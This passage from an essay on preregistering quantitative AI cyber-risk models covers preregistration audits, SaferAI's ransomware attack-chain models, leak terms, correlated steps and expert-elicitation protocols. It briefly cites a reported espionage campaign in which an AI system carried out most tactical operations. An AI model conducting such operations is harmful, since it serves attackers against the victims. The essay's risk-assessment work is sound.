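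That left 27 studies. Two followed their plans, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12 studies).

Many of these departures were probably harmless. Some researchers did not mention routine steps, such as removing duplicate internet addresses from an online survey. Claesen and colleagues did not assess whether the departures changed any results. They also gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so a team with a precise plan was more likely to be found departing from it. A low rate of detected departures can therefore mean that the plans were vague.

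A defensible change to a registered plan can still affect the findings. *Declining trends in adolescent alcohol consumption and related harms* (2026) re-examines Vieira and colleagues' review of trends in teenage drinking. After registering their plan, Vieira and colleagues decided to leave out data from 2020 onward because of the pandemic. This was reasonable, and their article mentions it, but not that the decision came after registration or that it reversed the direction of some results, which a critic learned from notes in their data file.

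Newer audits have found similar problems. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) reports that only four of the papers it checked (28 percent) either followed their plan or disclosed every change. Claesen and colleagues cite a study of gambling research that found undisclosed departures in 65 percent of 20 papers, although plans became more specific and researchers followed them more closely between 2017 and 2020. Wiseman and Watt note that even in medicine, which has longer experience with preregistration, the published primary outcome differs from the registered one in about a third of trials.

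Meta-analyses resemble risk models more closely than experiments do, because both calculate results from numbers that other people have produced. *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses* (2024) examined 35 preregistered meta-analyses. Only ten of the plans specified how the researchers would handle several results from the same study, although most of the finished articles did. A similar omission in a risk model would be registering the list of experts but not the method for combining their answers.

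### Registries for health economic models

Cost-effectiveness models are an even closer precedent, and Sampson and Wrightson proposed a public registry for them in 2017, after a similar call in 2010 had no effect. Each version of a model would have its own entry and permanent identifier, so that readers could follow the model's development. Volunteers would first enter existing models. Later, journals, funders and the agencies that assess treatments could require modellers to register before starting work.

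Progress since then has been patchy. Sampson, Arnold and colleagues, in *Transparency in decision modelling*, list registries or databases for diabetes and cancer models and mention general ones in development. They also warn that registration would give readers less information about a model than any other way of making modelling more open. In 2019, *Characterizing the Validity and Real-World Utility of Health Technology Assessments in Healthcare* still described a general registry with a linked database as a proposal.

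A registry may list finished studies rather than plans for new ones. *Development of a pharmacoeconomic registry* (2021) describes a collection of 65 such studies on the costs and quality-of-life effects of hormonal contraceptives. The registry helps people find existing work, but they can't use it to tell whether a modeller changed a model's structure after seeing the result.

Health economists do often write a plan in advance when they study costs alongside a clinical trial. This health economics analysis plan sets out which costs they will count and how they will analyse them. It is much like ordinary preregistration because they write it before the trial's data arrive. It offers less guidance for a model that uses other sources to project the trial's results over a patient's lifetime.

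Modellers have reasons to resist more openness. Emerson, Bacon and colleagues (2019), in *Publication of Decision Model Source Code*, report objections that publishing a model's code may expose intellectual property and that other people could misuse the model to support misleading claims. Sampson and Wrightson add that consultants and manufacturers may want to protect pricing information. AI companies have similar commercial concerns.

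Voluntary standards have also spread slowly. *Considering research waste in economic evaluations of low-dose computed tomography screening* (2026) reviewed 45 economic evaluations of lung cancer screening published since 2014. Only six reported using the field's main reporting checklist, which commits a modeller to far less than registration would. Agencies that decide which treatments to fund have more leverage. Under Portugal's new rules, described in *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal* (2026), applicants who use expert judgment must report their elicitation protocol and justify any deviation from it.

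The Mount Hood Diabetes Challenge is a network that includes most groups that have built diabetes simulation models. It meets every two years, and each group runs the same simulations, which the network defines beforehand. This makes differences between the results easier to trace to the models. At the fifth challenge, eight groups had four tasks, such as reproducing the results of major diabetes trials.

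The trials in that challenge had already published their results, so a group could have adjusted its model to match them. A stricter contest would use trials that were still running. For AI risk, organisers could give several teams the same ransomware scenario and the same parameter values, and ask each team to submit its structure before anyone calculated a total. The spread of totals would then come from the structures alone. It would give a regulator some idea of how far to trust a single team's estimate, though it wouldn't identify the best structure.

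### A template for registering a model

*Preregistration in diverse contexts* (Crüwell and Evans, 2021) provides a preregistration template for cognitive modelling, in which psychologists use equations to describe mental processes. In one common model, a person making a quick decision accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. A cautious person has a high threshold, and so decides slowly but makes fewer mistakes. Researchers can't observe the threshold directly, so they estimate it from people's speed and accuracy.

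Crüwell and Evans identified nine choices that such a modeller faces beyond the usual ones in an experiment. Most have a close equivalent in AI risk modelling, though Crüwell and Evans did not propose the equivalents in this table.

| Choice in cognitive modelling | Rough equivalent in an AI risk model |
|---|---|
| Type of model | Chain of attack steps or Bayesian network |
| Exact version of the model and its parameters | List of steps and their AND and OR relations |
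| Reasons for these choices | Reasons for including or omitting each step |
| Method of estimating parameters | Expert judgment, historical data or both |
| Settings and starting assumptions for the estimation | Wording of questions and background given to experts |
| Summary statistics to use, if any | Mean or median of the experts' answers |
| Method of drawing a conclusion from the parameters | Rule for comparing the total with a threshold |
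| Parameters that may differ between conditions | Parameters that access to AI may change |
| Robustness checks to run and report | Alternative structures to run and report |

The template requires modellers to give reasons because, if a model performs badly, its author can otherwise say that the faulty assumption was only a practical convenience and leave the main theory untouched. A plan that states which assumptions are central makes this harder. Crüwell and Evans also recommend using the word "only" often, because a promise to estimate four parameters does not otherwise rule out estimating a fifth.

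They also included a section for contingency plans, each with a possible problem, a criterion for deciding that it has occurred, and a response. For example, if the model can't reproduce a pattern in response times that the researchers specified beforehand, they switch to a second version already in the plan. The researchers can then change the model in a way they chose before seeing the results.

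Crüwell and Evans tried the template on existing data from 70 people to re-examine an earlier finding about how people balance speed and accuracy. They did not find the clear difference between two groups that the earlier study had reported. They also found that they had left a detail of how they estimated the parameters out of their plan, even though they had checked it several times. A first attempt at an AI risk specification will probably have larger gaps, since these were two specialists using their own template.

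The template covers only studies that use an established model as a measuring instrument. Crüwell and Evans consider the development of a new model exploratory and poorly suited to preregistration. Most AI risk modellers are still at that stage, so a template like this would suit them only once they have settled on a structure.

### The objection that preregistration can't fix weak theory

Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Preregistration Is Redundant, at Best* (2019) that a test is informative when a clear theory implies a particular result. Anyone can work out that prediction from the theory, so it doesn't matter when the researcher wrote it down. Registering a guess doesn't make a test more informative if the theory is too loose to imply anything definite. Haeffel makes a related complaint in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022): even if every finding in psychology could be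 replicated, the findings might still not add up to cumulative knowledge.

Critics also worry that preregistration rewards researchers for sticking to a plan they have learned is bad. Claesen and colleagues agree that strictly following a flawed plan is poor statistical judgment. But they reply, as do Crüwell and Evans, that researchers may depart from a plan if they disclose the change. The audits suggest that many researchers change their plans without disclosing it.

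Some evidence suggests that planning research in advance doesn't make it less creative. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports to be more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But journals had reviewed the plans for those reports, so the result may not hold for studies whose plans nobody reviewed.

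Crüwell and Evans accept that preregistration doesn't guarantee quality. Their main reply is that a plan helps readers who don't know a field well enough to work out for themselves what a theory predicts. They also reject the idea that modellers can rely on robustness checks instead. A modeller might run ten checks and report only the six that support the original result, so the plan needs to list the checks as well.

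Szollosi and colleagues are right that registration can't make up for weak theory in AI risk models. But the lack of strong theory also weakens their claim that the registration date is redundant. If a theory determined the structure, a regulator could check the model against the theory and ignore its history. Without such a theory, the date the structure was chosen is one of the few things about it that an outsider can verify.

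### Estimates that nobody can check

A trial's data can contradict what the researchers hoped to find. Of the 25 registered heart trials, 22 found no significant effect and one found harm, and the teams had to report this. A risk model has no equivalent of a null result. If the formula produces $20 million from experts' estimates, readers cannot tell from that figure whether fixing the structure made any difference. The main evidence for preregistration in other fields, a falling share of positive results, therefore has no direct counterpart in AI risk modelling.

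If registering the structure works, the gap in results between industry-funded and other health economic models should be smaller among registered models, which researchers could check. A similar comparison might one day be possible for AI risk. It would not require knowing the true risk, but it would need many more models than the field has.

The 12 heart trials that had a significant secondary result are more directly relevant, because their researchers already had several results and could have chosen which one to emphasise. A risk modeller with both a mean and a median has the same choice, and a plan that names one of them removes that choice whether or not a catastrophe ever happens.

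The undisclosed changes found by the audits may be a worse problem in AI risk modelling. When psychologists quietly change an analysis, another team can repeat the experiment and perhaps get a different answer. Nobody can rerun next year's ransomware attacks, so comparing the specification with the finished model may be the only way to discover a change. The Edinburgh registry's administrators have handled about 100 plans in 13 years, which suggests that careful review is practical in a small field. AI risk modelling is small enough for something similar.

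Some parts of a risk model can still be tested. Police reports and insurance claims might show how often victims pay a ransom, even if the total harm from a future AI system remains unknown. But modellers don't always run such tests when they can. *Identifying best modelling practices for tobacco control policy simulations* (2022) reviewed 25 models of the effects of smoking policies and found that only eight had been compared with outside data, although governments have counted smokers and deaths for decades.

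## Writing down the scope, decomposition and formulas

A written structure is specific enough when two people can build the model from it separately, enter the same parameter values and get the same total. Phrases like "where appropriate" fail that test. They are harmless in a research paper, but in a specification they let the modeller put off choices, possibly until after seeing the total.

### The question, the period and the unit of harm

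AI companies' own risk thresholds show how vague a question can be. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the companies' safety frameworks and found that many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few use numbers. The startup Magic set one threshold at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft proposed a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped the figure for unknown reasons.

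The unit of harm has to match the risk threshold. SaferAI measures all harm in US dollars, which makes scenarios easy to compare, although cyber attacks can also cause psychological harm or deaths. But California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A model in dollars can't be checked against the death threshold unless the modeller assigns a dollar value to a death, and the specification should then state that value.

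SaferAI's models cover about the next 12 months and assume that defences stay the same. That assumption would be hard to justify over five years, and it may be weak even over one, since Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that attackers and defenders both change their practices from month to month. A modeller can keep the period short and rebuild the model often, or add steps for how defenders respond, which would require estimating more parameters.

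Uplift also needs a fixed baseline. In SaferAI's baseline, any AI that attackers have is too weak to solve the study's easiest benchmark task. Many companies instead compare a new AI system with those already available, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If five successive systems each raise expected damage by 20 percent, no single comparison looks alarming, but expected damage has risen by 149 percent in total.

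### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues cut 560 possible scenarios to nine. They favoured historically common attacks, required that AI make a real difference, and removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates. Their methodology paper gives a slightly different list of criteria that includes novelty, which conflicts with the preference for common attacks. Neither list has a cut-off or an order of priority, so another team could apply the criteria faithfully and keep a different set of scenarios.

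Requiring that AI should make a difference in each scenario also limits what the results can show. If a team keeps only scenarios where it expects uplift, and then finds uplift in seven of nine, it has learned little about the other 551 scenarios. This is fine for finding where AI helps attackers most, but it would be misleading as a survey of cyber attacks in general.

In two pairs of scenarios, the main difference is the size of the target. One pair covers ransomware against small and large companies, and the other covers sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Comparing the scenarios within each pair helps show whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

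Comparing a set of scenarios with a checklist of risk dimensions can reveal what the set leaves out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes AI risks on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether a human or an AI acts, and whether the harm spreads through feedback loops. In all nine of SaferAI's scenarios, people use a capable AI system to cause harm on purpose, so the set has no accidents and no AI agent attacking on its own. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward familiar attacks and argue that novel ones probably make up a small part of the risk over 12 months. That may be optimistic, since in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations.

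Ranking attack types by reported losses and taking the top few is easy to reproduce, but it relies on past losses. Requiring at least one scenario for each type of attacker gives better coverage, although someone still has to choose which scenarios to include within each type. A modeller could also check whether the selected scenarios are unusual by comparing them with one or two drawn at random from those discarded.

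The specification should also state what share of the total risk the chosen scenarios represent. Participants in the workshop thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. If a regulator's limit for all ransomware is $250 million, the limit for the modelled scenario is $25 million if it represents a tenth of the ransomware risk and $50 million if it represents a fifth. Someone who sets the share after seeing the estimate can therefore choose whether the estimate exceeds the limit.

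### When to stop splitting

An expert may find it easier to estimate one narrow step than a whole attack, and a detailed model shows which steps hold attackers back. But Murray and colleagues point out that splitting a question can make the estimate worse. An expert who is asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on what usually happens, including methods that nobody has listed, but leaves those methods out when asked only about three specific ones. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so their combined answers may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

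SaferAI's general rule is to split until an expert can estimate each step and the steps capture the different ways AI could help. The team also avoids:

- steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path
- steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary
- steps that fail for the same reason as an earlier one, which would count the failure twice
- splits where choosing the parts introduces more error than leaving the step whole

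In the cyber models, the team starts from the 14 tactics in the MITRE catalogue and leaves out any whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. The list is public, so readers can see which tactics are missing, and this leaves analysts less freedom. The team splits a tactic, such as gaining access, into specific methods called techniques only when AI's help would differ between them, and it includes only the essential ones. It keeps a tactic whole if nobody knows how the attacker would proceed, as with many state operations, or if attackers nearly always succeed at it.

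These rules are sensible, but most of them need judgment each time. For example, the team "sometimes" set defence evasion (avoiding detection) at 100 percent because the estimates for other steps already included the chance of getting caught. A binding rule would specify for every scenario which steps include that chance. Otherwise a modeller could lower one scenario's total by adding detection as a separate step.

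SaferAI's most precise rule is not to ask experts how much AI would improve attackers' success at a step if they already succeed at least 85 percent of the time without it. Anyone can apply this rule the same way, and it saves a lot of work, since a single expert may otherwise have to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds. But it can hide part of AI's effect. If attackers have an 85 percent chance of success at each of three steps, their chance of succeeding at all three is 61 percent. If AI made all three certain, the real overall chance of success would be 63 percent higher than the model shows.

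### Asking for the total instead

SaferAI presented its models on the online forum LessWrong, where a commenter named Fabien questioned whether splitting the estimate into parts helps. Fabien guessed that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if someone described the AI system to them and asked directly for the annual damage. SaferAI's questions describe a hypothetical system by the hardest benchmark task it can solve, which omits much of what experts might know about a real system.

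Fabien's main objection was that a formula built for legibility leaves out considerations that could each change the answer massively. Profitable attacks attract more attackers. Companies that lose a lot of money improve their defences, governments may intervene, and defenders can use the same AI to find their own vulnerabilities first. An expert who estimates the total can account for all of this, at least roughly.

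The ransomware example shows how large these effects could be. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 2 to 4 percent. With 2,000 attempts at $500,000 per success, damage doubles from $20 million to $40 million. If the higher profits also increase the number of attempts to 3,000, damage reaches $60 million. If companies then improve their defences enough to lower the success rate to 2.5 percent, damage falls to $37.5 million. SaferAI's formula includes each of these numbers but doesn't model how a change in one affects another.

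Jakub Krys, a co-author of the SaferAI cyber report, replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. Fabien thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and that a formula chosen by the organisers hides this disagreement. Krys answered that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help to distinguish this from real disagreement.

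Krys also cited a textbook on expert judgment, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a quantity into parts improved people's estimates. He accepted that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model, and he was unsure whether better estimates of the steps give a better total when multiplied together. His stronger argument was that a single total can't show which step AI makes easier, so it doesn't help a company decide what to defend.

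That defence works well for choosing between safeguards but less well for comparing a total with a threshold, where the missing considerations Fabien raised matter most. Nobody in the exchange had tested the two approaches against each other on AI risk. For preregistration, a direct estimate has the advantage of leaving the modeller no formula to adjust, but each expert uses an unwritten formula that readers can't inspect.

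SaferAI would like to calibrate the detailed model against direct estimates of the total, but hasn't had the time or the money to pay enough experts. The team needs to define "calibrate" before starting, because if it adjusts the steps until their product matches the direct estimate, the detailed model no longer provides independent support for the total. A specification could instead require the team to collect the direct estimates first, publish both totals and leave the structure unchanged if they differ.

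### AND, OR and exclusive choice

Wherever steps meet, the specification has to state whether they combine by AND, OR or CHOICE. In SaferAI's example of a CHOICE, an attacker steals data either through disguised internet traffic or by having an insider carry it out on a USB stick, and using one route rules out the other because of the risk of exposure.

CHOICE also requires the modeler to specify how attackers choose. In the ransomware example, groups get in 9 percent of the time if they pick an entry route at random and 10 percent if they always pick the better one. The sentence "Attackers may also use phishing" could describe either case, or a third in which groups try both routes and get in 17.2 percent of the time.

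The order of calculation matters when routes share later steps. Suppose two entry routes work 60 and 50 percent of the time, and every attacker who gets in then faces the same step, which works 50 percent of the time. The chance of getting in is 80 percent, so the overall chance of success is 40 percent. Calculating each complete path separately gives 30 and 25 percent, and combining those with OR gives 47.5 percent. This is too high because the calculation counts the shared step as two independent tries. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps directly.

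### A term for routes nobody listed

A leak term is the probability that something happens by a route outside the model. With a leak term, the OR formula becomes:

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − route 1) × (1 − route 2)

SaferAI acknowledges that modellers normally include a leak term, but sets it to zero for simplicity, which assumes that the list is complete. In the ransomware model with one entry route, a leak of 3 percent raises the chance of getting in from 10 to 12.7 percent, and expected damage from $20 million to $25.4 million, just over the regulator's threshold.

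Steps joined by AND can need a leak term too. The ransomware model requires the group to encrypt the victim's files, but some victims might pay just to stop the group from publishing stolen data.

When incident reports record how attackers got in, a modeller can estimate the leak from the share of cases that fit none of the listed routes. The modeller has to guess the leak for a harm that has never happened. Carlsmith guessed an extra percentage point or two for scenarios outside his six premises, and called this "especially unprincipled" in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

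A guessed leak is useful in a frozen model. If a colleague later thinks of phishing, the leak already covers it, so there is less reason to add a step and raise the total. But hardly any evidence constrains the leak, so it would be the easiest number in the model to adjust. The modeller should therefore fix its value, or the method for estimating it, before seeing any other answers.

### Dependence between steps

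A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters that could be correlated. Each parameter can be paired with nine others, and multiplying ten by nine counts every pair twice. In general, n parameters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters form 10 pairs and twenty form 190. Jackson and colleagues argue for small models in the workshop paper on this basis, because each extra step adds one parameter and many relationships.

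The 45 correlations also have to be consistent with each other. For example, if one step has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. Experts who guess the correlations one pair at a time can easily produce a set that is mathematically impossible.

Most current models assume independence instead, which can cause a large error. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each succeeds half the time on average. If the steps are independent, 6.25 percent of attacks succeed. But suppose half the groups are skilled and succeed at each step 80 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 20 percent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 percent, but 20.6 percent of attacks succeed, more than three times as many, and skilled groups carry out nearly all of the successful ones.

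SaferAI deals with part of this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right overall probability even when the steps are related. This works only if completing a step implies having completed all the earlier ones, so the question has to say so. In the four-step example, an expert would need to answer 50, 68, 76 and 79 percent, because the groups that remain after each step are increasingly the skilled ones.

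Uncertainty about AI also makes parameters depend on each other. An AI system that is better than expected at writing malware is probably also better at evading detection, so if one estimate is too low, the other probably is too. SaferAI captures some of this dependence by linking the steps to benchmark scores and keeping each expert's answers together. A modeller could also add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, or use a copula, a formula that makes parameters rise and fall together without changing the range of any one of them. Krys explained that SaferAI left copulas out because they need extra parameters, and poor estimates of those could do more harm than good.

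Treating the steps as independent is a reasonable default for a first model, provided the modeller also commits to running an alternative with strong dependence. Writing only "We treat the steps as roughly independent" does not commit anyone to checking the assumption.

### Distributions and the figure to report

For Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller has to turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. SaferAI uses beta distributions for probabilities, because these stay between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities such as damage it uses a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value, a most likely value and a highest value. Its average is:

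average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the damage per attack is at least $100,000, most likely $500,000 and at most $5 million, the average is about $1.2 million. Doubling the maximum to $10 million raises the average to about $2 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the maximum, which is the figure experts have least experience of, and no simulated attack can exceed it. A lognormal distribution has no maximum, so it allows for rare disasters, but its average can be just as sensitive to how far the upper tail extends.

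The choice of output affects how the simulation has to work. Each run of Murray and colleagues' simulation gives the expected damage for one set of parameter values. The spread of results therefore shows how unsure the experts are about the average year, but not how much damage varies by chance from year to year.

An attack on a power grid might have a 1 percent chance of happening each year and cause $10 billion in damage if it did. The expected annual damage is $100 million. If the experts are certain of both numbers, every run of the simulation gives $100 million, so it shows no chance of damage above $1 billion when the real chance is 1 percent. To estimate that chance, the modeller needs a second layer of simulation that draws what happens in a particular year. Murray and colleagues describe this as a possible extension and advise modelling extreme outcomes separately.

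A team that will compare expected damage with a threshold doesn't need the second layer, but one that wants the probability of a disaster does, and should find this out before the freeze. The wordings below are invented for the ransomware example.

| Item | Loose wording | Binding wording |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Estimate the ransomware risk from this AI system | Estimate ransoms and recovery costs, in 2027 US dollars, for US companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, from attacks that begin in 2027 |
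| Scenarios | Model the most important types of attack | Model the eight types with the highest reported losses in 2024–2026 in a named database, plus two drawn at random from the rest |
| Splitting | Break steps down where useful | Use the four listed steps; split one only if two of three reviewers say before the freeze that they can't estimate it whole |
| Combination | Attackers may also use phishing | Each attempt uses one entry route, with phishing in half of attempts and a software flaw in the other half |
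| Leak term | Other routes are possible | Add a 3 percent chance per attempt of getting in by an unlisted route |
| Dependence | Treat the steps as roughly independent | Each probability assumes success at all earlier steps; also run and report a version with the two middle steps merged |
| Distributions | Fit a suitable distribution | Use beta for probabilities and lognormal for damage, fitted to each expert's 5th and 95th percentiles |
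| Result | Compare the estimate with the threshold | Compare the mean of 100,000 runs with $25 million |

### A network that includes defenders

SaferAI's structure is mainly a chain of attack steps. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues propose a network that also includes the conditions that affect those steps. Each variable has a few possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. In their phishing example, the AI's command of language and the company's email filter both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious message.

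Including an email filter in the model can reverse its conclusion about whether AI makes phishing more successful. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 percent of people clicked on links in phishing emails that AI had researched and written, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. Out of 1,000 recipients, that is 540 clicks instead of 120. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25 percent of phishing emails. If every company used such a filter and it worked as well in practice, about 28 of the 1,000 emails would get through, resulting in about 15 clicks, fewer than the 120 before either side had AI. If only half the companies used the filter, there would be about 277 clicks, more than twice the number before AI.

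A model with fixed defences can't represent this, which is a strong argument for the network. But the network needs more parameters. If the chance that an employee opens the message depends on three variables with three states each, the modeller needs a probability for each of 27 combinations. A fourth three-state variable raises the number to 81. The standard form of network also can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders adapting to each other unless the modeller adds a separate copy of the variables for each period.

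A specification for a network has to list the variables, the arrows and the boundaries between states. "Low, medium or high detection" is too vague, because a filter that stops 90 percent of phishing could count as medium or high. The final variable needs boundaries too. Jackson and colleagues suggest it might have states from "Low" to "Intolerable", and accept that statistics can't settle what is intolerable.

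They draw the structure and fill in the probabilities in separate steps, so a modeller could freeze the structure before estimating anything. But their phishing network is only an illustration, and they found no standard method for turning the results of AI tests into probabilities. SaferAI's models, by contrast, have already produced estimates. SaferAI also stores its chain as a Bayesian network, but a simplified one that can't be used to infer earlier steps from later ones. For a first preregistered model, a chain is easier to fix completely, and the modeller could add one defence variable where it seems likely to matter most.

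### Fixing several structures

A modeller who can't defend one structure over the others can register several, along with a rule for reporting them. In psychology, running every reasonable combination of choices and showing all the results is called a multiverse analysis. The ransomware example has three open choices: how to treat phishing (leave it out, let groups use both routes, or make them pick one at random), whether to merge the two middle steps, and whether to add a step for backups. These give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 structures.

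The 12 estimates range from $12.6 million to $68.8 million, and seven are above the $25 million threshold. A regulator who sees all 12 can tell that the verdict depends on the model's structure, which a single estimate would not show. But the range and the number above the threshold depend on which structures are included.

| Set of structures | Number | Median estimate | Mean estimate | Above $25 million |
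|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 12 | $26.6 million | $30.8 million | 7 |
| Without the option of using both entry routes | 8 | $22.6 million | $24.2 million | 4 |
| Without the backups step | 6 | $35.2 million | $36.2 million | 4 |

Removing one of the three phishing options moves both the median and the mean below the threshold. A modeller could defend the removal by saying that few groups use both routes in one attack. Adding near-copies of an option has a similar effect, because each copy counts as another structure. For example, five versions of the pick-one option with slightly different shares would pull the median toward that option without adding any new idea.

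A modeller can weight the structures to correct for near-copies and to reflect that some are more plausible than others. Bayesian model averaging sets these weights partly from data. Each structure starts with a weight based on how plausible it seemed beforehand, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what happened. Jackson and colleagues, in their workshop paper, cite weather forecasting, where this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unadjusted set of forecasts.

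Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the data can't change the weights given to each structure much, so the weights remain opinions. For example, the lowest and highest of the original four ransomware structures give $20 million and $68.8 million. The average of these two is $24.9 million if the higher one has a weight of 10 percent, and $25.4 million if it has a weight of 11 percent. A regulator could not determine from the available evidence which weight is right.

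Workshop participants nevertheless largely agreed that the field should expect to need several models, partly because different questions call for different structures. A model for checking a threshold should be most reliable near that threshold, while one for choosing safeguards has to represent how each safeguard works. There is also deep uncertainty about which structure is right. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, confidence in the result should rise, and if they don't, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter.

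This works only to the extent that the models are really different. Two teams that use the same MITRE tactics, the same nine experts and the same benchmarks may agree because they make the same mistakes.

Jackson and colleagues add that models can disagree about total damage and still agree about which safeguard is best, which may be all a decision-maker needs. The ransomware example shows that this agreement has to be checked. Suppose one safeguard halves the success rate of attacks through software flaws, and another cuts the chance of successful encryption by 30 percent. If software flaws are the only way in, the first safeguard reduces damage from $20 million to $10 million and the second reduces it to $14 million. If groups also use phishing in every attack, the first reduces damage from $34.4 million to $25.2 million and the second reduces it to $24.1 million, so the second is slightly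 better.

For a decision about a threshold, a practical compromise is to register one main structure, a short list of alternatives and a rule for what happens if they disagree. A cautious rule would require safeguards if any listed structure gives an estimate above the threshold, but it would also give a developer a reason to leave out structures that give high estimates. The regulator could reduce that problem by letting an outside critic add one structural option before the freeze. In the ransomware example, a developer might register the eight structures without the both-routes option. If a critic then added that option, the median would rise from $22.6 million to $26.6 million.

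## Fixing how experts are chosen, informed and questioned

Once a model's structure is fixed, its parameters still have to be estimated, and two expert panels can give very different answers to the same question. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour online pilot on one step of a cyber attack. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group has a 25 percent chance of developing working malware without AI, and asked how likely the group would be to succeed with an AI system that could solve a particular hacking puzzle but nothing harder. The experts were split into two groups, which used the same materials and procedure, and considered five puzzles of increasing difficulty.

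For the fourth puzzle, the three experts who answered in Group A settled on 55, 60 and 60 percent, while the two in Group B both settled on 33 percent. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI system that capable would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real malware development is messier than a puzzle, and that few people know how to use AI well for it.

Discussion pushed the groups further apart. Group A's average answer rose from 52 to 58 percent, while Group B's fell slightly, from 33.5 to 33 percent, and the answers within each group moved closer together. Five people are too few to show how discussion usually affects estimates. But if SaferAI had run only one group, it would have reported near-agreement on a figure that depended on which group it had run.

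### Choosing experts and excluding answers

SaferAI invited 20 people to the pilot. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and the team later excluded two more, so only five people's answers covered every puzzle. Murray and colleagues report that the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its full study of the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed. People who accept such invitations may worry about AI more than those who decline, and the team can't check this from nine acceptances.

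A specification can at least stop the team from choosing experts for their views. It can state the required qualifications, list candidates in the order they will be invited, and set a minimum panel size. If someone declines, the team invites the next person on the list.

Jackson and colleagues note that specialists who understand both AI and the field at risk are rare. Generalist forecasters with good track records can sometimes compete with specialists, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of an attack. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters. A team that recruits both should decide beforehand whose answers will go into the model.

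In the pilot, the team excluded two experts because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. That is a good reason, but the team already knew their answers when it excluded them. The published table doesn't appear to include those answers, so readers can't work out how much the exclusion changed the result. A comprehension test before the first estimate would catch most misreadings before anyone knows how they would affect the total. If the team finds others later, it can report the result with and without the excluded answers.

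Strange answers are harder to handle than misread questions. In the full study, one expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI skill. Either answer could be a mistake, or the expert could believe that AI tools hinder attackers. The fairest rule is to list such inconsistencies in advance, return every answer that shows one to the expert who gave it, and keep whatever the expert replies.

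### What the experts read and hear

SaferAI gives its experts historical rates, incident reports and similar past cases, along with the baseline value of each parameter. This material helps people who would otherwise be guessing, but it also anchors them, pulling their estimates toward figures they have just seen. A briefing that describes three famous break-ins will probably produce higher estimates than one that describes three failed attempts. The specification should therefore include the whole briefing pack, and a critic could add a page to the pack before the freeze.

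Experts in the pilot asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the puzzle once or every time. Some had already answered on different assumptions. The later study defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. But in the discussion under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's online post about its models, Krys wrote that experts often disagree about what even very narrow questions mean. Rehearsing the questions with two or three people who won't join the panel can expose the worst ambiguities before the wording is final.

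The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Some participants in the pilot felt pushed to raise their estimate for each new puzzle because they knew the puzzles were getting harder. Showing all the puzzles at once may create the same pressure. A team could give each expert the puzzles in a random order, although experts would then find it harder to give consistent answers. No order is neutral, so the team should choose one and record it.

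A facilitator who states no opinion can still influence the estimates by choosing which disagreements the group discusses. If she asks only the pessimists to defend their estimates, the average will probably fall. A binding protocol might require the group to discuss the ten parameters with the widest spread of answers, and have both the highest and lowest estimators explain their reasons. The facilitator would give no estimates, and someone with no stake in the result would be a better choice than the person who built the model.

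### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used a protocol called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer, learn what the others think and answer again. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and nobody has to agree or change their answer. Murray and colleagues describe the four steps:

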